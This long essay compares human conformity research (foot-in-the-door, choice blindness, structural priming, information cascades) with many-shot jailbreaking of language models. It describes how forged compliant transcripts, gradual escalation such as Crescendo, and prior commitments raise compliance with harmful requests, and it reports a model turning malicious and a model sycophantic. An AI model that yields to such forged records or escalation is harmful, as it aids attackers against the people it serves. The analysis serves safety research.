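A 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues found that this foot-in-the-door technique has a weak effect on average, and nearly half the studies found no effect or one in the wrong direction. Macmillan's textbook section *7.5 Compliance* says the technique often doubles or triples the share of people who agree, which is too optimistic as a general rule.

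Macmillan explains the effect with Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people partly infer their attitudes from what they freely do, much as an outside observer would. A woman who has put up a road-safety sign may conclude that she is the sort of person who supports good causes, and so agree when someone asks her to support a different one.

If Bem is right, a person learns from their own behaviour in the same way as from other people's, so the difference between the two is smaller than it looks. For a language model there may be no difference at all, because "What kind of assistant am I?" and "What kind of assistant is this script about?" could be the same question, and a compliant answer is evidence about both. The petition result also has a counterpart in Anthropic's experiments, where varied examples made the model comply with requests on a topic the examples hadn't covered.

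*Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) found something like self-perception in GPT-4o. After the model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, its ratings of him shifted towards the essay's position, and they shifted more when the prompt had let it choose which essay to write. Any persuasive essay in the context might move the ratings, whoever wrote it. The effect of choice is harder to explain that way, but Bem's theory predicts it, because behaviour under orders reveals little about a person's attitudes. A model could also have learned this pattern from descriptions of the human experiments.

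The commitment test by Meincke and colleagues is closer to Freedman and Fraser's design. The model first complied with an easier request on a related subject. It then complied with the harder request 83% of the time, compared with 47% when the harder request came alone. The model wrote the earlier answer itself, unlike the answers in a many-shot prompt.

The control conversation had no earlier exchange, so the 36-point difference combines the effect of having complied with the effect of having related material in the context. Other prompts in the study help to separate these. In two prompts meant to test reciprocity, the user supplied an answer to an easier request as a favour and then made the harder one. Compliance was only 24% or 31%, depending on how much trouble the user claimed to have taken, so related material didn't have the same effect when it came from the user. In another prompt,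 the user only mentioned that the model had discussed such procedures before, and compliance was 19%.

These comparisons suggest that it matters whether the assistant gave the earlier answer, and that a displayed answer has more influence than a claim about the past. But Meincke and colleagues didn't design the prompts to test this. A user who arrives with ready-made instructions may also look more suspicious than one who asks a question. A fair comparison would put the same earlier answer, word for word, in the assistant's turn in one prompt and in the user's turn in another.

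Even if models respond to their own commitments, a many-shot prompt is an unusual case of the foot-in-the-door technique. Freedman and Fraser needed only one small request before a much larger one, whereas many-shot prompts use dozens of examples that are typically about as harmful as the final request. The Crescendo attack is a better match because it escalates gradually, and it succeeded against GPT-4o far more often than many-shot prompts did.

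### A false record of one's own choices

The assistant never gave the answers that a many-shot prompt attributes to it. People don't usually face a forged record of their own behaviour, but some psychologists have used a magic trick to create one.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a Swedish park to fill in a survey on a clipboard. Participants rated, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 statements about morality. Some got general principles, while others got current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

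The statements to be reversed were on a lightly glued slip of paper on the first page. When the participant turned that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off the page, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning next to the participant's original ratings. Someone who had agreed that monitoring should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked the participant to read three of the statements aloud, including two that had been reversed, and explain the ratings.

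Participants noticed about a third of the reversed principles and almost half of the reversed issues at the time. A few more said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. 69% of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Those who objected usually assumed they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost nobody suspected a trick.

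People were more likely to notice a reversal when their original rating was stronger, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when that rating was a 1 or a 9. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing.

Researchers call this choice blindness, and first showed it in an experiment about attractive faces. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps when they received the face they had rejected. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that people come to like the rejected option more immediately after the swap.

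This looks much like what happens to a model in a many-shot prompt. Someone else has written the record, the person treats it as their own, and what they say next fits the record rather than their earlier opinion. No crowd is involved, and the experimenters were careful not to express a view.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested people and models on similar tasks. Fifty people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choices. Four times per person, Wu showed them the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of these swaps. Wu then had 15 language models make similar choices and calmly told them they had preferred the other response. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

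Most models therefore did much better than people, but they had the advantage that their real choice and their reasons for it were still in the context. When Wu had the models state their choice without giving reasons, four became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected the claim almost every time. They could refer back to the choice they had stated, or compare the two responses again.

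Wu's false claim contradicted a true record that the model could read, whereas a many-shot prompt contains only the false record. A model normally has no memory of earlier conversations to compare it with, and even its own decisions within a conversation exist only as text. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which a model must secretly choose one of ten options. Nothing in the model corresponds to a choice at that point, because every run has the same transcript and therefore the same model state. When the context did contain a choice, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

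The same argument applies to compliance. Suppose a model really has answered a hundred harmful requests, and someone gives the exact transcript to a fresh copy. The weights and the context are identical, so both copies assign the same probabilities to the next token. Real compliance can have a different effect from a forged transcript only if it left something else in the context, such as the model's private reasoning, or if the forged answers are worded differently from what the model would have written.

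People can recognise a false record of their own behaviour better than a model can, because they remember their own lives. Anyone given a transcript of a hundred occasions on which they had helped criminals would know it was false. The participants in the park were deceived only about a mark they had made on a form minutes earlier, on questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. A closer human comparison would be someone with severe amnesia who finds a diary in what looks like their own handwriting.

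But a model still has its weights, much as the amnesiac still has a character. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025) found that models tended to stick to an earlier answer when they could see it. When the researchers replaced the visible answer with a wrong one, the models changed it significantly more often. They were evidently comparing the record with what they had learned in training instead of just copying it. Refusal training could similarly help a model by making a compliant transcript look unlike anything it would have written.

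This protection differs from memory in how it responds to more evidence. Another hundred pages of a record won't convince a person who knows it is false, and may make them more suspicious. In Anthropic's law, that resistance would be a large K, but the training that Anthropic tested mainly raised C, which made the forged record less convincing at first without giving the model firm grounds to reject it.

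Researchers could test whether models ever recognise such a record as a forgery by adapting the *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026). The benchmark replaces every occurrence of one word in a model's unfinished reply, then checks whether the model remarks on the odd word or says that someone has swapped it. Researchers could instead replace a refusal with a compliant answer and look for the same reactions.

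### Repetition without any social meaning

People also repeat patterns that give them no information about themselves or anyone else. In 1986, the psychologist Kathryn Bock had participants repeat a sentence and then describe an unrelated picture. They tended to reuse the sentence's grammar. After repeating "Alice gave Bob a book", a speaker is more likely to say "The student sent the professor a letter" than "The student sent a letter to the professor", which means the same thing.

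In a 2016 meta-analysis of 73 articles on structural priming, Mahowald and colleagues estimated that a sentence form people would otherwise use half the time rises to 63% after one example, or 77% if the example and the new sentence share an important word such as the verb.

A similar effect on movement is called automatic imitation. Around 2000, Marcel Brass and colleagues found that people lift a finger faster when they see a hand lift the same finger than when they see it lift a different one. The movement they see influences them even when the task gives them no reason to copy it.

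Priming resembles many-shot jailbreaking in several ways. People can be primed by what they hear as well as by what they say, so the effect doesn't depend on whose behaviour it was. The result with swapped labels is similar. Priming can also transfer between sentences that share no words, but it is stronger when they share some. Similarly, compliant examples can influence requests on other topics, but they often work better when the topic is the same.

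Language models show structural priming too. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024) used it in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* to investigate how models learn from examples. In people, an unusual sentence structure primes more strongly than an ordinary one, which psychologists call the inverse frequency effect. For example, English speakers normally say "gave the judge a book", so hearing "gave a book to the judge" has a larger effect on what they say next.

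If priming just meant that a recently used form stays active for a while, it wouldn't matter how surprising the sentence was. The effect makes sense if people adjust their expectations in proportion to their error. In the simplest version:

new expectation = old expectation + s × (1 − old expectation)

Here s is the size of the adjustment. If s is 0.1, hearing a form expected 20% of the time raises the expectation to 28%. Hearing a form expected 80% of the time raises it only to 82%.

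To look for this in models, Zhou and colleagues built 92,400 pairs of sentences from 22 verbs. The two sentences in a pair shared no content words. They measured how strongly the model preferred one form in the second sentence:

preference for the "to" form = P("to" form) / [P("to" form) + P(other form)]

All seven models showed ordinary priming. The three versions of GPT-2, the smallest models, showed no inverse frequency effect. In the three versions of Llama 2, the effect was in the expected direction but often too weak to rule out chance. It was clearest in GPT-3, the largest model, though only for sentences whose recipient was a pronoun. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) also found signs of the effect in modern models.

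Zhou and colleagues concluded that larger models learn from their context in proportion to their errors, but they don't assume that the mechanism is the same as in people. Similar behaviour may have different causes. GPT-2, for example, repeats grammatical structures as people do, but apparently without responding to surprise.

Many-shot jailbreaking shows a related pattern, in which resistance falls further in a model that initially gave compliance a lower probability. If α is 0.5 and K is zero, going from one example to four reduces resistance from 4 to 2 in one model and from 8 to 4 in another.

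The simple rule above doesn't produce a power law. With a constant s of 0.1, each example removes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the gap shrinks exponentially. To get a power law, s has to shrink with each example. If s is a/n for the nth example, the gap falls roughly in proportion to n^(−a). Any running average works similarly, because the nth item moves the average by 1/n of the difference between that item and the previous average. An attention head that averages the examples could therefore behave like an error-driven learner without calculating an error as a separate step.

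In a follow-up, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) searched for an error signal inside Llama models. They recorded the activations that followed priming sentences and added their average to the model while it processed a new sentence on its own. This was enough to cause priming, at least from the middle layers onwards. The activations contained information about how far the priming sentence had departed from the model's predictions, and editing that information changed the model's later preferences. But without such editing, the added activations didn't reproduce the stronger effect of surprising sentences. So the models contain an error signal, but the experiment didn't show that they use it to learn.

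People and models can also respond very differently to repeated exposure. In *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), both judged sentences in an invented language. People quickly learned the word order, and those who saw the harder patterns often enough improved on these too. GPT-4o and o3-mini didn't improve over time. They never accepted an incorrect sentence, but o3-mini rejected nearly all the correct ones and GPT-4o rejected about 40% of them. The models may have learned more than their judgments showed, because a model with a strong tendency to reject sentences can reject correct ones even after learning the pattern.

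The biggest difference from jailbreaking is that priming changes the choice between two acceptable sentences, such as "gave a book to the judge" and "gave the judge a book". Watching a hand move may speed up someone's own finger movement by a fraction of a second, but it doesn't make them do something they believe is wrong. Human priming therefore provides no evidence that repetition alone could overcome a rule.

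That gap may be narrower for a model, because a refusal and a full answer are both continuations of a text. A steady tendency to repeat the form of recent answers might outweigh refusal training without the model making anything like a decision to break a rule.

Repetition of form can't be the whole explanation, though. Discriminatory and deceptive answers have the same form, but examples of discrimination alone didn't get Claude 2.0 to help with deception.

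## Are following a crowd and learning from examples the same kind of inference?

Since repetition of form doesn't fully explain many-shot jailbreaking, the model may be drawing an inference from the examples. People who follow others for information are also drawing an inference. An argument that the two effects share a mechanism therefore goes like this:

1. In informational influence, a person treats what others do as evidence about something hidden, such as which answer is right or what is acceptable in this place.
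2. In in-context learning, a model treats the examples in its prompt as evidence about something hidden, and adjusts roughly as Bayes' theorem requires.
3. A run of compliant answers is behaviour that the model observes.
4. So a person who follows a crowd and a model that gives way to a many-shot prompt are making the same kind of inference.

The second premise is plausible but unproven, since non-Bayesian formulas fit models' learning curves about as well as Bayesian ones do. The first premise has a longer history, because economists have worked out exactly how a rational person should learn from what others do.

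### When to ignore your own evidence

In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that perfectly rational people can all make the same mistake by copying one another. They called this herding or an information cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines a cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice no longer depends on their private information.

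Suppose a red urn holds two red balls and one blue, and a blue urn holds two blue and one red. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin. Ann, Bob and Carol each draw a ball from it in private, put it back and announce which urn they think it is. Each ball drawn has a two-in-three chance of matching the urn's color.

Ann draws red and says "red". Everyone can tell what she drew, so the odds in favour of the red urn are now 2 to 1. If Bob also draws red, he says "red". If he draws blue, his ball cancels Ann's, and he tosses a coin to decide. Suppose he says "red".

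Carol can't be sure what Bob drew. If the urn is red, he had a 5/6 chance of saying "red" after Ann did (2/3 for a red ball, plus half of the remaining 1/3). If it is blue, he had a 2/3 chance. His answer therefore multiplies the odds that the urn is red by only 1.25 (5/6 ÷ 2/3).

| What Carol knows | Odds in favour of the red urn |
|---|---|
| Ann said "red" | 2 to 1 |
| Bob said "red" too | 2.5 to 1 |
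| Carol's own ball is blue | 1.25 to 1 |

Even if Carol draws a blue ball, the urn is still more likely to be red (about 56%). She should say "red" whichever ball she draws, so her answer gives the next person no information. That person faces the same choice and should also say "red", as should everyone after them. A hundred people saying "red" are therefore no better evidence than Ann and Bob were.

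In this game, a cascade settles on the wrong urn about 29% of the time. A long line of rational people therefore does hardly better than one person guessing alone, who would be wrong 33% of the time. If people showed one another their balls instead of only announcing their guesses, the evidence would keep growing and they would eventually settle on the right urn.

Nobody in this example wants to fit in. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that people's behaviour can converge even when nobody is penalised for being different. In one of their real cases, patients on a transplant waiting list turn down good kidneys because earlier patients did.

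Cascades are also fragile. If the next person could draw two balls and both were blue, the odds in favor of red would fall from 2.5:1 to 0.625:1, and that person should say "blue" no matter how many others had said "red".

### How people play the game

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested the theory with draws from a hidden urn. Participants announced their guesses one after another and earned money for naming the right urn. Cascades usually formed when the early guesses agreed, making it rational to follow them.

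This supports the first premise, but a participant who simply copied the majority would often have made the same choices. Later researchers therefore looked for situations in which imitation and good reasoning would lead to different choices.

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 such experiments. The average player went against their own signal only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right. A rational player would do so whenever it was more likely wrong than right. The odds that Carol's blue ball is wrong are only 1.25 to 1, so the average player in her place would have trusted it. In a 2008 version of the analysis, players earned 53% of the possible payoff in situations where they should have followed others.

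In a comment on *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected that the paper's test estimated how reliable the signals were, although the true values were known, and so could find errors where there were none. A later review of both analyses still concluded that people follow others only when they have enough to gain.

That review appears in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018), which also found the opposite mistake. Some participants watched a series of guesses by people whose signals were right two times in three. These participants also had private signals, which were right four times in seven, about five times in seven, or six times in seven.

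The watchers with the best signals should always have trusted them. Their signals were right six times in seven, which gives odds of 6 to 1, while a run of identical guesses reflected at most two real signals, which together give odds of 4 to 1. But when the guesses against their signal outnumbered those for it by four or more, the average watcher in this group followed the majority. They would have earned more if they had never seen the guesses. Watchers with the weakest signals were too reluctant to give them up.

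So a longer run of imitators persuades people more, even when the extra imitators add no information. In this respect, people resemble a model that becomes more compliant with every example. March and Ziegelmeyer point out that a rational herd, by contrast, is no harder to overturn after many imitators than after a few.

### One opinion, many copies

People may follow long runs because they forget that the people in them were copying too. *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018) isolated this error with a task that requires no reasoning about probability. Each participant saw a private number and tried to state the sum of all the private numbers so far, including their own.

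When participants answered one at a time, they only had to add their number to the previous person's answer, and 75% did so. They earned 76% of the maximum, slightly more than the 71% they would have earned by ignoring everyone else.

In another version, four people answered at once in each round. Suppose every private number is 1. The first four people each answer 1, for a total of 4. The next four each add their own number to that 4 and answer 5, for a total of 20. But there have been only eight private numbers so far, so the true sum is 8. To get from 20 to 8, someone in the third round must subtract three times the first round's total, because all four second-round answers include that total.

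Some participants subtracted, in about 35% of the cases where the need was clearest. But most counted the early numbers repeatedly, and most games ended with answers about ten times too extreme. On average, participants would have done better if they had ignored the others.

People make a similar mistake with ordinary claims. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion when all the reports came from one original source as when the sources were independent. This happened even right after they had said independent sources were more believable. But *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* found that people give independent sources more weight once they have seen enough claims.

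A many-shot prompt is an extreme case of copied opinion, since the whole script usually comes from one attacker. Anyone who took two hundred of its answers as two hundred independent signs of what assistants find acceptable would make the same error as the participants in Eyster and colleagues' study.

### Models that watch other models

If the premises are right, models should also herd when each one can see what earlier ones chose. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues tested this with 13 models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). They adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Some participants saw how often others in their group had downloaded each song, and early leads that arose by chance grew into lasting popularity.

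In the new version, thousands of copies of one model, each with an invented taste in music, took turns. Each copy picked four titles from a list of 48 newly generated songs, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In 16 groups, copies could also see how many recommendations each song had received from earlier copies. Eight of these groups saw the songs in random order, and eight saw the most popular songs first. The researchers compared these groups with copies that saw no counts.

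The counts shifted every model's recommendations from those it made alone. By the researchers' measure, the average shift was about nine times the human figure when the songs were in random order and four times when the popular ones came first. Models designed to reason before answering shifted much less than the others, and GPT-5's shift was close to the human one.

Herding among people also tended to correct itself. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than earlier choices did. The models showed no consistent trend, and when popular songs came first, the average change was close to zero.

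Nothing in the experiment rewarded agreement, so this herding can happen without a wish to fit in. But Hashemi and colleagues treat the comparison with people as only a rough guide, because people heard the songs and downloaded them, while the models read lyrics and made recommendations. A title is also weak evidence of a song's quality, so the count can have more influence on the choice. When models could judge the lengths of lines for themselves, most followed the group less often than Asch's students had.

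Fifty recommendations from copies of one model should also count for less than fifty from different people, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. The strong response to the counts suggests that the models, like Eyster and colleagues' participants, didn't discount enough, although the experiment didn't test this directly.

### What is the model trying to work out?

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion may not follow. A doctor interpreting a blood test and a spam filter may both apply Bayes' theorem, but nobody would use a study of doctors to predict which emails the filter will block. The comparison between people and language models also depends on what each is inferring.

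Carol is trying to infer which urn is in use, and a driver in a littered garage is trying to infer what behavior is acceptable there. A model reading a many-shot prompt may instead be inferring what kind of character is speaking. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. On this view, the text so far is compatible with many possible characters. Each new line makes some of them less likely, and the model continues the text as a character that still fits.

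Marks and colleagues develop this idea into the persona selection model. Pre-training teaches a language model to play many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users normally talk to.

Some of their best evidence comes from training. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with security flaws in response to ordinary requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people. This makes more sense as an inference about character than as a learned habit. Someone who secretly puts flaws in code is more likely to be malicious, but a habit of writing bad code gives no reason to expect talk of harm. When the requests explicitly asked for flawed code, the same training did not have this broad effect, presumably because the code then showed only that the assistant followed instructions.

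Examples in a prompt seem to act on the same part of the model as training. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found directions in models' activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Both training and examples in the context could move activations along a trait's direction and strengthen the trait, and adding the direction to the activations produced the behaviour. One would expect this if many-shot examples changed the model's estimate of which character it is playing.

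A shared source should affect the two kinds of inference in opposite ways. If someone wants to know what assistants generally find acceptable, learning that one person invented all two hundred answers makes them nearly worthless as evidence. If the task is to predict how the script continues, the same fact makes another compliant answer even more likely, because a writer this consistent will probably stay consistent. A test could tell a model either that a single writer invented the examples or that they came from two hundred unrelated conversations. If the model complied less when told of a single writer, that would suggest it was reasoning about what is acceptable, as a careful person would.

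Predicting the script can't fully explain a trained model's behaviour, however. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was tossing a coin to decide between a harmless probability problem and a harmful task. The model had to continue the user's words, so pure prediction should have made both results about equally likely. It completed the message with the harmless result 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the trained model consistently favoured the outcome the Assistant prefers, while the version without assistant training usually gave each about 50%. Training evidently left preferences that influence the text even when the Assistant isn't speaking.

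Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the choice of character explains. The driver's inference is similar at a high enough level of abstraction, since he works out what kind of place the garage is. But he can conclude that people litter in this garage without learning that he is a litterer himself. When a model infers that the speaker is an assistant who complies, that inference also determines what the model will do next.

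### Conformity learned from human text

A second argument for similarity doesn't require the two inferences to match. Models may have learned conformity from human writing, which is one explanation for their votes on the fruit. If developers build the Assistant out of characters from that writing, it may inherit their conformity.

Marks and colleagues give evidence for the second step. The Assistant's activations lie close to those for helpful, professional human characters. Templeton and colleagues found features, or patterns of activation, that are strongly active when people in a text are being sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Artificially activating these features made the Assistant behave in the same ways. The character's human origin also sometimes shows in odd ways. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar.

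Descriptions of a behaviour in the training text can influence a model even without demonstrations. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many descriptions of an assistant called Pangolin that answers in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it used German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin's answers. A model could pick up conformity from descriptions in the same way.

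This argument works much better for reported majorities than for many-shot jailbreaking. A sentence about what most students do affects a model only if the model has learned what usually follows such sentences. But a long series of examples can teach a model to do something that no human community does.

Bigelow and colleagues tested such a case. The model had to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the researchers had swapped the meanings of the labels. Pre-training would have taught the model the ordinary meanings, so it had to override them with the new ones it learned from the examples. The formula that described how models took on a personality also described this task well, although the task involved neither a personality nor a group to agree with.

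Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial text that contained nothing about people, yet the models could infer from examples which random process had produced a sequence. Learning from examples therefore doesn't require learning to conform. Human text may still affect what a model concludes from a particular set of examples, because the model learned from that text what a compliant or malicious character is like.

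The two explanations lead to different predictions about training. If developers removed every description of people following others from the training text, models should be much less influenced by reported majorities but still learn swapped labels as easily as before. Nobody has done this at scale, and it would be hard to do cleanly because conformity appears in so much writing.

### Approval without a wish for it

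The opposing argument relies on Wang's claim that a model has nothing to gain or lose. If that is right, a model has no counterpart to normative influence, the wish to fit in that accounts for part of human conformity. Experiments on people would then be a poor guide to models.

One reply is that a system can behave as if it sought approval without wanting it. Marks and colleagues describe how this could happen. If a company trains a model to keep users engaged, the model could learn to switch to whichever character holds a particular user's attention, even though none of those characters aims to keep users engaged. The model as a whole would then pursue engagement much as a plant grows towards light.

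A trained tendency to please people would also be a functional counterpart of the wish for approval if it had the same causes and effects. The models' votes partly fit this, since several models conformed more when votes were recorded by name. But a model that only portrays a person who wants approval could vote the same way.

A functional counterpart to seeking approval may still lack something important, which is the way people adjust when approval stops coming. Someone who agrees with new colleagues and finds that they despise flatterers will probably become more independent. A model can react to disapproval in the conversation, but its weights stay the same, so any lasting pull towards agreement comes from what earlier raters rewarded. In that respect, the pull is more like a habit of politeness than a search for friends.

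The dispute matters less for many-shot jailbreaking than it seems to. A tendency to please the user would give a model a reason to comply even without examples, because the user is already asking for an answer. That could affect how firmly the model refuses at the start. But it doesn't explain why the model is more likely to comply after a hundred examples than after ten, unless the examples also show that people in this conversation approve of compliance.
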